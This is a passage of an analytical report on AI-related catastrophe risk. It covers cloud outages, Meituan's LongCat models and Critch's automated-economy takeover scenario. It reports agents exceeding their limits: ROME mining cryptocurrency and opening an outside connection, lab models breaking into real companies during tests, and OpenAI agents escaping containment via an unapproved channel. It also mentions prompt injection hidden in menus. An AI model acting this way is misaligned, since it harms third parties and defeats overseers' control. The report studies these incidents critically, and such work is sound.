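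CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix machines that were already stuck. Someone often had to repair each computer in person, in many cases with a USB stick. CrowdStrike said about 99% of the affected systems were back online ten days later. In contrast, a small group of engineers could repair AWS's outage centrally, for every customer at once. A central fault can be quicker to fix than millions of local ones, although recovery then depends entirely on that small group.

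The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It would take about 1,850 events of that size to reach $10 trillion. Worldwide losses were surely higher, but not hundreds of times higher.

### Why so few people died

These failures did not cause a global catastrophe mainly because they were short. The outages at AWS and Amazon's shop lasted hours and the CrowdStrike repairs took days, but most stocks of food and medicine last longer than that. The failures were also partial, since the CrowdStrike update did not affect Mac or Linux computers and most of AWS's other regions kept working normally in October 2025.

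People also found cruder ways to do the same job. When a Microsoft outage in November 2026 stopped British police forces from receiving online crime reports, the forces asked people to phone about urgent matters, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. Some systems also fail into a safe state. A ground stop strands passengers, but the aircraft it keeps at the gate are not at risk of a midair collision.

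None of this rules out deaths from the outages. A cancelled scan or a late prescription might kill someone months later, and a few hundred such deaths spread over many countries would be very hard to detect. But a global catastrophe would involve tens of thousands of times as many deaths.

There is also little data on long outages. Financial Express cites a tracker that lists 62 major failures at four big cloud companies since January 2020, 18 of them in 2026. Even if all 62 had ended within days, the chance that any given outage lasts longer could still be up to about 5%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials).

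### Hospitals, payments, water and power

Even hospitals, which seem the obvious weak point, would still have their doctors if they lost their computers. About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day. If every hospital on Earth lost its software and deaths rose by a tenth, it would take about 19 months to reach 10 million extra deaths. If deaths doubled, it would take two months. Staff would get better at working with paper charts well before then.

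A payment failure doesn't kill anyone directly, but it can stop people from buying food and fuel that shops have in stock. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London, and misconfigured control logic contributed to an outage of about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists banks, courts and hospitals among those affected. Customers of the payments firm Revolut had trouble using their cards across Europe. When payments fail, shops can take cash or write down what people owe, and a government could order them to. That might work for some weeks if suppliers also agreed to wait for payment.

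Losing water would leave far less time, since a person without any dies in about three days. Ten million deaths would require the taps to run dry in several very large cities at once, with no tankers, wells or rivers as a substitute. Pumps usually run on each utility's own control equipment, and workers can often operate them by hand, so a cloud outage shouldn't stop them. An outage could stop them if utilities moved those controls to a shared cloud and workers forgot how to run the pumps by hand.

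Dependence on the cloud would matter most for electricity, because the other three need electricity and so does the cloud. If grid operators came to need the cloud to run the grid, neither could restart until the other was working. AWS had a small version of this problem in October, when its engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. If power and computing depended on each other in dozens of countries, an outage of hours could become one of weeks, and the estimates for food, insulin and dialysis would then start to apply.

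War can also prolong an outage. Drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later. Customers had to move their work to other regions, which was possible only because those regions had not been attacked.

AI could add to these dependencies in a way not seen in any of the outages. The AWS engineers who cleared the queue of leases had no procedure to follow and had to work one out carefully. If a company replaced such engineers with AI agents running on a rented model, a cloud failure might disable the agents along with the systems they were supposed to repair. The October 2025 outage took ChatGPT offline, and Haranas reports that Microsoft's outage a year later affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. Many companies renting the same model could also receive the same bad advice in the same week, so engineers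 at one firm couldn't count on those at other firms having got it right.

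## LongCat: a food-delivery company's large language model

A company that rents a language model depends on the model's builder, whose main business may have little to do with AI. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trains general-purpose models called LongCat, which can write software, answer science questions and operate other programs. Anyone can download them and use them for purposes unrelated to food.

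### From meals to 1.6 trillion parameters

Meituan founded the LongCat team in 2023, according to Reuters. The team released its first open model, LongCat-Flash, on 1 September 2025, according to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025).

LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only a small share of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its design, called a mixture of experts, divides parts of the model into many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Meituan also included some experts that pass a token on unchanged, so that easy tokens need less computing. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 18.6 billion to 31.3 billion parameters used per token.

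LongCat-2.0 followed on 30 June 2026. Its figures below come from Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*. A model card is the description a developer publishes alongside a model. The last row is an estimate.

| | LongCat-Flash | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 560 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token, on average | 27 billion | 48 billion |
| Training tokens | more than 20 trillion | more than 35 trillion |
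| Training computation | 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations |

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares LongCat-2.0 with a model of similar size from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek used Chinese chips only to run its finished model, which takes far less computing than training one. Meituan didn't name its chip supplier, but said it used Huawei's software for communication between chips. If Meituan's claim is right, American restrictions on chip exports didn't stop a delivery company from training a model of this size.

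Meituan published the model's weights (its parameters) on 6 July. LongCat-2.5, a successor of the same size that also works with images, came out on 2 November. Its weights followed a week later, according to IT之家's *美团龙猫开源 LongCat-2.5 模型*.

### Estimating the training computation

The estimates in the table come from a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

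For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter in use and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. For LongCat-2.0, this gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

or about three times the figure for LongCat-Flash, released ten months earlier.

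The estimate is approximate, partly because its inputs are approximate. Meituan's token count is "more than 35 trillion", while 王, in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, gives 30 trillion, which would lower the estimate to 8.6 × 10²⁴. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. This could matter because Meituan trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens of very long documents. The estimate also excludes later training on coding and other tasks, unless the token count includes it. The estimate is too high if the 48 billion parameters it counts include some of the 135 billion in a lookup table, because a lookup takes almost no arithmetic.

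Meituan's hardware figures provide a rough check on the estimate. The company reports "millions of accelerator-days", where one accelerator-day is one AI chip running for a day. If that means two million, 50,000 chips would have needed 40 days, and each would have had to average 58 trillion useful operations a second to match the estimate. Modern AI chips can manage several times that, so the estimate is plausible. But it is too imprecise to show whether the model falls above or below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold used in European law.

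### How LongCat compares with other models

LongCat-2.0 is a capable model but was well behind the leaders by late 2026. The best independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models and combines the results into an index. Opper's *LongCat 2.0*, which relays those results, ranked the model 186th of 633 in September.

LLMBase gave LongCat-2.0 an index score of 33.5 in July, and Opper gave it 19.7 in September. The model probably didn't get worse, because its coding score was 45.3 both times. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, and Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed. In August, Willison (2026) reported a score of 53 for each of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, which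 has about a sixtieth of LongCat's parameters. If those scores used the same version as LongCat's 33.5, LongCat was 18.5 points behind the much smaller Qwen model.

Artificial Analysis found that LongCat-2.0 correctly answered 78% of the difficult science questions in the GPQA Diamond test, while Meituan reports 88.9%. The two may have used different instructions or settings, but the 11-point gap is a reason not to take Meituan's other scores at face value. The leading models of late 2026 score between 93% and 97% on the same test, according to a table from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

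Meituan's coding scores look better. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks a model to fix problems in real software, it reports these results:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 |

Meituan measured LongCat's score itself and copied the others from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may have differed. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, a blog post for a company that sells AI customer-support software, adds that Meituan corrected some faulty tasks before running the test. Such corrections can easily change the ranking of models with scores this close, though they may have been sensible. On a 700-task test, LongCat's lead over GPT-5.5 would be about six tasks. Nugraha also points out that Meituan compared LongCat only with proprietary models and left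 out the open ones that a user would most likely choose instead.

Meituan says LongCat-2.5 scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5 on several tests. That would be a large improvement in four months, but the scores are again Meituan's own measurements, and Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 by then.

### What Meituan uses its models for

Meituan has used earlier LongCat models in its apps, in assistants that recommend restaurants and hotels, order food and book rooms. People used the service more than 100 million times during the May holidays, according to company figures reported by Inc. Russia. Meituan didn't say how it would build LongCat-2.0 into its existing services.

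Such an assistant makes recommendations, as a recommender system does, and then acts on them. Suppose a user asks for dinner for four, without peanuts, for under 200 yuan. An ordinary recommender would list twenty restaurants and leave the user to read the menus. The assistant can choose the restaurant, fill the basket and place the order, and Meituan's dispatch software then sends a courier. The user may see only one option, so a bias in the ranking has more influence. A mistake wastes the user's money, and if the food contains peanuts, it could cause an allergic reaction.

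Unlike a ranking formula, a language model may also treat text it reads as an instruction, so a dishonest restaurant could hide a sentence in its menu telling assistants to order the most expensive dish.

LongCat is less suited to dispatch itself. Meituan's dispatch software has only seconds to assign a whole city's orders, and Opper lists a wait of 2.58 seconds before LongCat-2.0 produces its first token. A language model would be far too slow and expensive for that job, but it could handle exceptions, such as a courier with a flat tyre or a customer who has moved. 王, a journalist, expects Meituan to use LongCat-2.0 to pass on dispatch instructions and handle complaints, but this use is unconfirmed.

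Meituan also offers restaurants and shops a tool called Miaoshou, which runs on LongCat models. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Miaoshou analyses a business's figures and can carry out tasks in the business's systems, within limits the business sets. Several restaurant and drinks chains already use it. It is a small version of the agent imagined earlier, which half the restaurants in a country rent. If Miaoshou became that popular, one bad update could disrupt thousands of firms' stock orders and prices on the same day, while the same family of models was choosing restaurants for their customers.

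None of this is close to a global catastrophe. If the assistant handled a tenth of Meituan's 60 million daily orders and got one in a hundred wrong, 60,000 orders a day would be wrong, but for most people this would only be an inconvenience. More importantly, the company's AI could now do damage through any account that someone connects to it.

The delivery business also helps make the models more capable. The LongCat team built one of its tests, VitaBench, from real business situations. For LongCat-2.5, Meituan turned agents' failures in real use into new training tasks, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). A company with millions of orders a day regularly deals with late couriers, closed kitchens and confused customers. An agent that learns to handle these problems may also get better at other work where plans go wrong.

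Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors in August that the company would not become a "token factory" and that its models would support its main business. But Meituan designed LongCat-2.0 largely for writing software, and promoted its ability to build a gaming website and write a novel in the launch announcement. Reuters suggests that Meituan may be looking for new sources of revenue as its margins shrink.

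### Language models in social media feeds

Social media companies could use the same kind of model to rank posts, but the cost is a serious obstacle. Suppose a platform's users refresh their feeds five billion times a day, and a language model reads 300 candidate posts of 100 tokens each for each refresh. At LongCat-2.0's list price of $0.75 per million tokens, the reading alone would cost about $112 million a day.

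It would be much cheaper for the model to process each post once and save its output for a simpler program to use. For 100 million new posts a day, that would cost $7,500. Piccardi and colleagues divided the work similarly in their experiment on X.

X, by contrast, published code in January 2026 for a feed that ranks posts with a neural network adapted from Grok-1, a general-purpose language model. X trained this network to predict likes, replies and other reactions, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of those predictions, as older feeds do. The network therefore borrows a language model's design, but it is still a narrow system that can't write code or book a hotel. The feed is also newer than the algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues tested in 2023, so their results may not apply to it.

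Shopping and delivery companies have gone further than this, because a sale made by an assistant can cover more computing costs than one more post shown in a feed. Reuters reports that Alibaba, Meituan's rival, has also been expanding assistants that complete purchases. Even at these companies, the language model seems to work alongside the older recommenders and dispatch systems rather than replacing them.

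If language models did take over ranking, the company could change a feed with a written instruction. It might tell the model to show fewer posts that call for violence, which could have helped in Myanmar, where Facebook had too few competent Burmese moderators. It could just as easily tell the model to favour the government. Engineers can already do both with ordinary software, but they need examples and separate training for each purpose. A language model makes it quicker to do this in many languages at once.

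### Safety tests

The LongCat-2.0 model card reports results on ten benchmarks, covering coding, search, writing, mathematics and similar skills. None tests whether the model helps people make weapons or attack computer networks, or whether it obeys an instruction to stop. Meituan says it has not comprehensively evaluated the model for every possible use, and it makes developers responsible for checking safety before using the model in sensitive settings.

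LongCat-2.0 has no known separate safety report. As of August, Nugraha had found only a launch post and no technical paper. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) later described one component, the method that helps the model work with long texts, and reported tests of that method on the smaller Flash models. Meituan may well have run safety tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't tell what it tested, what the model did or what result would have stopped the release.

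Moonshot published somewhat more about its open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, including a score of 74.7 on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100. The score measures ability and doesn't show that the model is safe, but a bank or hospital can at least use it to judge what sort of attack to prepare for. The LongCat-2.0 card gives no comparable figure.

### What happens after release

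Meituan released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without asking. A hospital could use it to summarise records, an army to plan supplies, and a criminal to look for security flaws in a company's software. Each would connect it to different accounts and machines, which Meituan couldn't see. A user could also retrain it to remove any refusals Meituan built in. If Meituan later found a dangerous fault, it could fix the version on its own servers, but it couldn't recall or switch off copies that others had downloaded.

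Many people used LongCat-2.0 before they knew who had made it. From about late April 2026, a free model called Owl Alpha was available on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can try many companies' models. Users compared its answers with LongCat's and concluded that it was the same model. Meituan says a preview version became one of the three most popular models on OpenRouter. So developers were using a delivery company's AI because it was free and useful, and the company's original business made no difference to what they could do with it.

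The smallest setup Nugraha describes for running a private copy needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, which is far beyond a home computer but within reach of many companies, universities and governments. The model card listed about 1,500 downloads in the month to early September. OpenRouter and Meituan's own service are much easier to use, but they can cut off customers who misuse the model.

The release probably adds little to the risk of deliberate misuse for now, because a criminal who wanted an open model could download a better one. It also lets outside researchers run the safety tests that Meituan hasn't published, and a company with its own copy can keep working if Meituan's servers fail or Meituan withdraws the model. Meituan retired six Flash models a month before it launched LongCat-2.0.

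## Agents from Alibaba and Meta that acted outside their tests

Meituan hasn't published any test of how LongCat behaves when it has tools and a network connection. More is known about models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, companies that grew out of online shopping, social media and search. In 2025 and 2026, models from all three did unintended things on real computers.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

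Research teams linked to Alibaba built ROME, an agent that mainly writes and repairs software. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), also mentions planning trips and operating graphical interfaces. ROME is small, with 30 billion parameters, and uses 3 billion of them per token. LongCat-2.0 has more than fifty times as many total parameters.

Alibaba's main business did influence the training. Using real product catalogues, the teams built an imitation online shop where a model could search, check product details and place orders. They also wrote a test called ShopAgent, based on real shopping-assistant requests. On single requests, ROME scored 34.5%, slightly ahead of GLM-4.6, which has nearly twelve times as many parameters. But most of the early training material was code, some of it from about a million software repositories.

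ROME learned partly by trial and error. It worked on each task in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else, where it could run commands and programs. It earned a reward only if its finished work passed every test.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself.

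In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have given someone a way past the firewall. It also used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of a task it had been given. The researchers list the consequences as lost computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational exposure. They don't say how many chips the agent used, how much it earned or who controlled the outside computer.

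In response, they wrote ordinary-looking tasks with traps in them, such as a coding job that the agent could finish more easily by altering protected system files. They then used examples that avoided the traps for further training. Their published tests of ROME cover coding, tool use and general tasks, so the results don't show whether the new training worked.

### What the press added

The passage got little attention until the head of another AI company posted about it on X in March 2026, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Some later coverage gave the agent a motive. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a way to get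 a high reward.

The technical report doesn't establish either claim. It vaguely describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of tool use during training, and it quotes no reasoning by the agent about money. The reward it describes depended on passing tests, and mining doesn't pass tests.

The mining could also have been a by-product of the training method. When an attempt succeeded, the method gave credit to every step in it, including useless ones. If the agent happened to mine during a few successful attempts, training could have strengthened the habit even though mining didn't help with the task. Live Science suggests that the idea of mining may have come from the training data. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) instead connects the case to the instrumental convergence thesis from the paperclip story. The published evidence isn't enough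 to decide between these explanations.

The agent may not have been ROME. The passage calls it only "the agent" and appears in a section on gathering training examples, for which the teams also ran other models, including Anthropic's Claude. ROME, or an early version of it, is still the most likely candidate because the passage refers to reinforcement learning.

Two other details in the coverage go too far:

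- heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers ruled out an instruction planted by someone else. They wrote only that the task prompts didn't request mining or the connection, so the agent could still have picked up an instruction from a file it opened.
- Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model. The technical report's account of the response covers only the new data and the tasks with traps.

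No outside investigator seems to have examined the logs, and neither Alibaba nor the lead author, Weixun Wang, immediately answered The Block's questions. The firewall alerts make it fairly likely that the suspicious traffic was real, but only the researchers' own account supports the claim that a model caused it unprompted.

### Meta's model and its testing partner

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that also works for OpenAI and Anthropic, ran the test. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently" gave the model internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model then exploited a security flaw in the other company's service.

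The only report of damage comes from unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, which relays a report in The Information, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it altered the victim's internal environment. Meta and Irregular did not name the victim or specify the changes. Irregular alerted Meta to the incident. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, but doesn't seem to have published one.

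Irregular said the incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* also treats an escape and out-of-scope behaviour as different problems. A model that breaks through a barrier shows more ability than one that uses a connection left open. Using the open connection is still a problem, because a careful human tester who unexpectedly could reach the real internet would probably stop and ask.

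Irregular later published its own account. One critic told The Record that an outsider could not check it. The account included no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for judging those fixes.

### Google's disclosure in September

Google's Gemini had done much the same in May, also in tests run by Irregular. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had again left internet access on. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In two other tests, it found login details that companies had exposed online and used them to enter real systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

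Irregular didn't tell Google until late July. Google then informed the three companies and the federal authorities but not the public, on the grounds that the model had done no damage. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

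Google also says the model disconnected once it recognised that the systems were real. If so, it behaved better than the models in the other cases. But Google hasn't said which version of Gemini it was, and outsiders would need the logs to see how far the model went before it stopped.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Models from companies whose main business is AI also acted outside their tests. Anthropic announced on 30 July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during Irregular's exercises. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that the instructions had described the targets as simulated and cut off from the internet. In one case, according to The Record, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In another Irregular test, an OpenAI model broke into a real website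 that had the same name as the test's fictional target.

In a separate, more serious incident in July, OpenAI agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

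| Developer | Main business | Task | Access | Outcome | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-linked teams | Online retail | Training, mostly on coding | Cloud servers and chips | Outside connection, cryptocurrency mining | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |
| Meta | Social media | Hacking exercise | Internet, by mistake | Intrusion at one company, reported changes to its systems | Irregular |
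| Google | Search and advertising | Hacking exercise | Internet, by mistake | Intrusions at three companies, no damage according to Google | Irregular |
| Anthropic | AI models | Hacking exercise | Internet, by mistake | Intrusions at three organisations, malicious package on 15 systems | Anthropic, in a review of past tests |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | AI models | Hacking exercise | Internet, by mistake | Intrusion at one website | Not stated |
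| OpenAI, Hugging Face | AI models | Cybersecurity evaluation | Isolated environment, until the agents got out | Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the attack |

### What the comparison says about the starting sector

Similar training and similar access may have produced similar conduct. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make their money in different ways, but each had a general-purpose model that could find security flaws, and each model got into real systems when Irregular's tests left the internet open. Google's and OpenAI's models made the same mistake about a name. Meta's origins in social media did not visibly protect against this. ROME is also consistent with this explanation, because the trouble came while the agent was running code and nothing connects it to shopping.

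However, the evidence for this from the four companies is weaker than four independent cases would be. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, so some of these incidents are closer to one repeated accident than to independent ones. Irregular had also asked the models to break into something, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what a shopping assistant would do unprompted. ROME is the only case in the table that helps answer that question. Meta and Google also run large AI laboratories, so they are poor comparisons for a parcel firm with a modest model.

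The other reading is that so few incidents, found in such different ways, can't show how often any company's models misbehave. The number of test runs is available only for Anthropic, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. If each incident was a single run, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. Meta's single incident would mean a rate nearly five times Anthropic's if it came from 10,000 runs, but about a quarter of Anthropic's if it came from 200,000.

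Even Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how its models behave when they can reach systems outside the test. A model can't enter a real company's systems during a run with no internet connection. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate among those runs would be one in 333.

Disclosure also depends on whether anyone looks for a lapse or asks about it. Anthropic searched its records, Alibaba's firewall happened to catch the traffic, and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper called. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. A delivery company that never runs such tests would have nothing to disclose, no matter how its model behaves.

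The two readings are compatible because one is about whether a social media company's model will break into other firms' computers, and the other is about how often such models do so compared with an AI laboratory's. Meta has confirmed one well-documented case, which is enough to refute the idea that such a model won't do it. Nobody has published the count of comparable tests needed to compare how often it happens.

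### How far these events were from mass harm

ROME's known damage was wasted computing power. An agent in its position could have threatened lives only by getting from the training servers into systems that hospitals, utilities or payment firms depend on, then keeping them down for weeks while engineers tried to remove it. The technical report mentions attempts to reach the internal network but no break-in at a customer, and it doesn't describe the agent copying itself to other machines. ROME was also a fairly weak programmer, completing only about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

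Meta's model got into one company and Google's got into three. The NotPetya worm hit thousands and still fell far short of a global catastrophe. Neither model is known to have spread from victim to victim as NotPetya did, or to have controlled anything people need to stay alive. Meta's case is harder to judge because the victim is unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many others depend on that company.

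The package that Anthropic's model published could spread because strangers could install it. But it ran on only 15 systems, a tiny fraction of the number that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed. The OpenAI model that mistook a real website for its target affected only that site.

The Hugging Face attack came closest to showing the abilities a catastrophe would require. The agents found their own way out, worked together in large numbers and persisted, but they lacked access to a critical system. Hugging Face mostly serves software developers, and it ended the intrusion by disabling a service and removing the agents' access. Agents with the same skills would be much more dangerous inside a power company's control systems. To cause a catastrophe, though, they would also have to get into many such companies and overcome both the repairs and the staff who can run equipment by hand.

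Ordinary customers are giving agents access on purpose. Meta released a consumer agent called Muse in September 2026, and people have downloaded it more than ten million times, according to Lebanon24. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Muse took unrequested actions when Meta's employees used it. It also reports that some employees feared Muse was mixing up accounts and exposing private data. One employee was chatting with Muse about the weather and tides when it sent a message listing bank balances. Meta says its staff test different versions from the public one.

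Muse reaches far more people than any of the agents in the table, but it can do only limited harm to each person. If a bad update made it waste $100 for each of ten million users, the loss would be $1 billion, far below the threshold, and banks could probably reverse some of the payments. The risk would grow if people relied on such an agent for medicine or wages, or if companies let it run their suppliers' accounts.

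## The production web: a scenario of fully automated companies

In a scenario called the production web, companies automate themselves until they can run, trade and expand without people, and people can no longer stop them. An early step is a company letting software run its suppliers' accounts. The AI researcher Andrew Critch published the scenario in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and later retold it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. None of the companies intends harm, and most are in ordinary trades such as construction and haulage. The main objection is that the owners would notice the danger long before people lost control, and would make the companies stop.

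### From management software to a closed loop

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell the story in roughly this order:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and it replaces even some chief executives.
2. One company develops a version that does engineering, including improvements to the management software.
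3. Firms that insist on keeping people can't match the prices of firms that don't. Almost all either automate fully or close. Most workers get generous severance pay, goods become cheaper, and life improves in almost every country.
4. Automated firms prefer to deal with each other because those deals go through faster. A group of them can eventually supply everything the others in the group need.
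5. Auditors can't work out how the firms produce so much so cheaply. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
6. People realise that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen start to run out.

The 2021 version ends in extinction, while the later one allows for a shutdown followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. A famine that killed one person in 800 would kill more than 10 million people, so even the better ending could be a global catastrophe. In this scenario, unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating social harms, people get little warning because most of them are better off for years.

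### Why freight is in the loop

Critch's original list of industries included materials, real estate, construction, utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Critch and Russell added freight and logistics. The table illustrates how these six industries could sustain each other.

| Industry | What it supplies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Steel, concrete, chemicals | Digging machines, power |
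| Utilities | Electricity, water | Turbines, spare parts |
| Construction | Factories, roads, power stations | Steel, concrete, land |
| Real estate | Land and premises | New buildings |
| Robotic manufacturing | Robots, vehicles, spare parts | Metals, power, factory space |
| Freight and logistics | Transport between the other five | Vehicles, power, roads |

An automated mine is useless if nothing carries its ore to a smelter. As long as people drive the trucks and load the ships, they can stop the whole production web by refusing to work, and a government can order them to stop, but automating freight would remove that option.

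Today's routing software mostly decides who carries what and in which order, and people do the carrying. An automated freight industry would also need driverless vehicles, robots to load and repair them, and software to handle customs and insurance.

A completely closed loop would be hard to achieve. Suppose the six industries depend on 1,000 kinds of task, and each has a 99.9% chance of running without people. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Companies would work hardest to automate the tasks that still needed people, so the real chance might be higher. But people could lose control before the loop closed. For example, a few thousand technicians might still work in the power stations, but everyone else might depend too heavily on the electricity to let them walk out.

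### A process that runs whichever firm goes first

Critch compares the scenario to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, robust because it recovers from disturbances and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who does which part.

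He thinks that competition to produce more, and faster, is a process of this kind. If one haulier refuses to automate its dispatch office, its customers move to a haulier that has done so. Persuading or shutting down a single company therefore achieves little, and it may be easier to change the rules for all of them. Critch tells the story in four versions to make the point:

| Version | What happens differently |
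|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers, then engineers. Banks are too slow for the automated firms, which switch to digital currencies. |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers, then managers. |
| Banks adapt | Some banks automate themselves and keep the firms' business. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. |
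| Trading programs | Self-running organisations bargain by email for a cut of the profits. Within about two years they are covering the Earth with factories. |

All four end the same way. On this view, the starting sector affects only the order of events and perhaps their speed.

Critch wrote all four endings, so they illustrate his claim but don't provide separate evidence for it. Whether the claim holds depends on how strong the competitive pressure is. A later commenter on the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that dismisses all its workers.

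In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch argues that industries such as healthcare, agriculture and education serve people rather than machines, so if they stay rich and influential, they have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Although it may not matter which industry automates first, it could matter a great deal which ones still have money and political influence afterwards.

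### The flash crash of May 2010

The best real precedent is the 2010 stock market crash, which Critch and Russell cite. Trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes.

According to American regulators' later reconstruction, a fund company started a program on the afternoon of 6 May, when traders were already nervous, to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program based its selling speed on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Buyers withdrew, and the fall in prices spread to individual shares.

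After about 13 minutes, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and most were near their earlier levels within about 15 minutes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage afterwards. People did cancel the trades, but software they had installed in advance stopped the fall, faster than any committee could have.

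The crash supports one part of the production web scenario well. The selling program followed its owner's instructions, other firms' programs reacted in those firms' interests, and together they produced a result that hardly anyone wanted. If the $1 trillion in losses had lasted, they would have been a tenth of the $10 trillion threshold.

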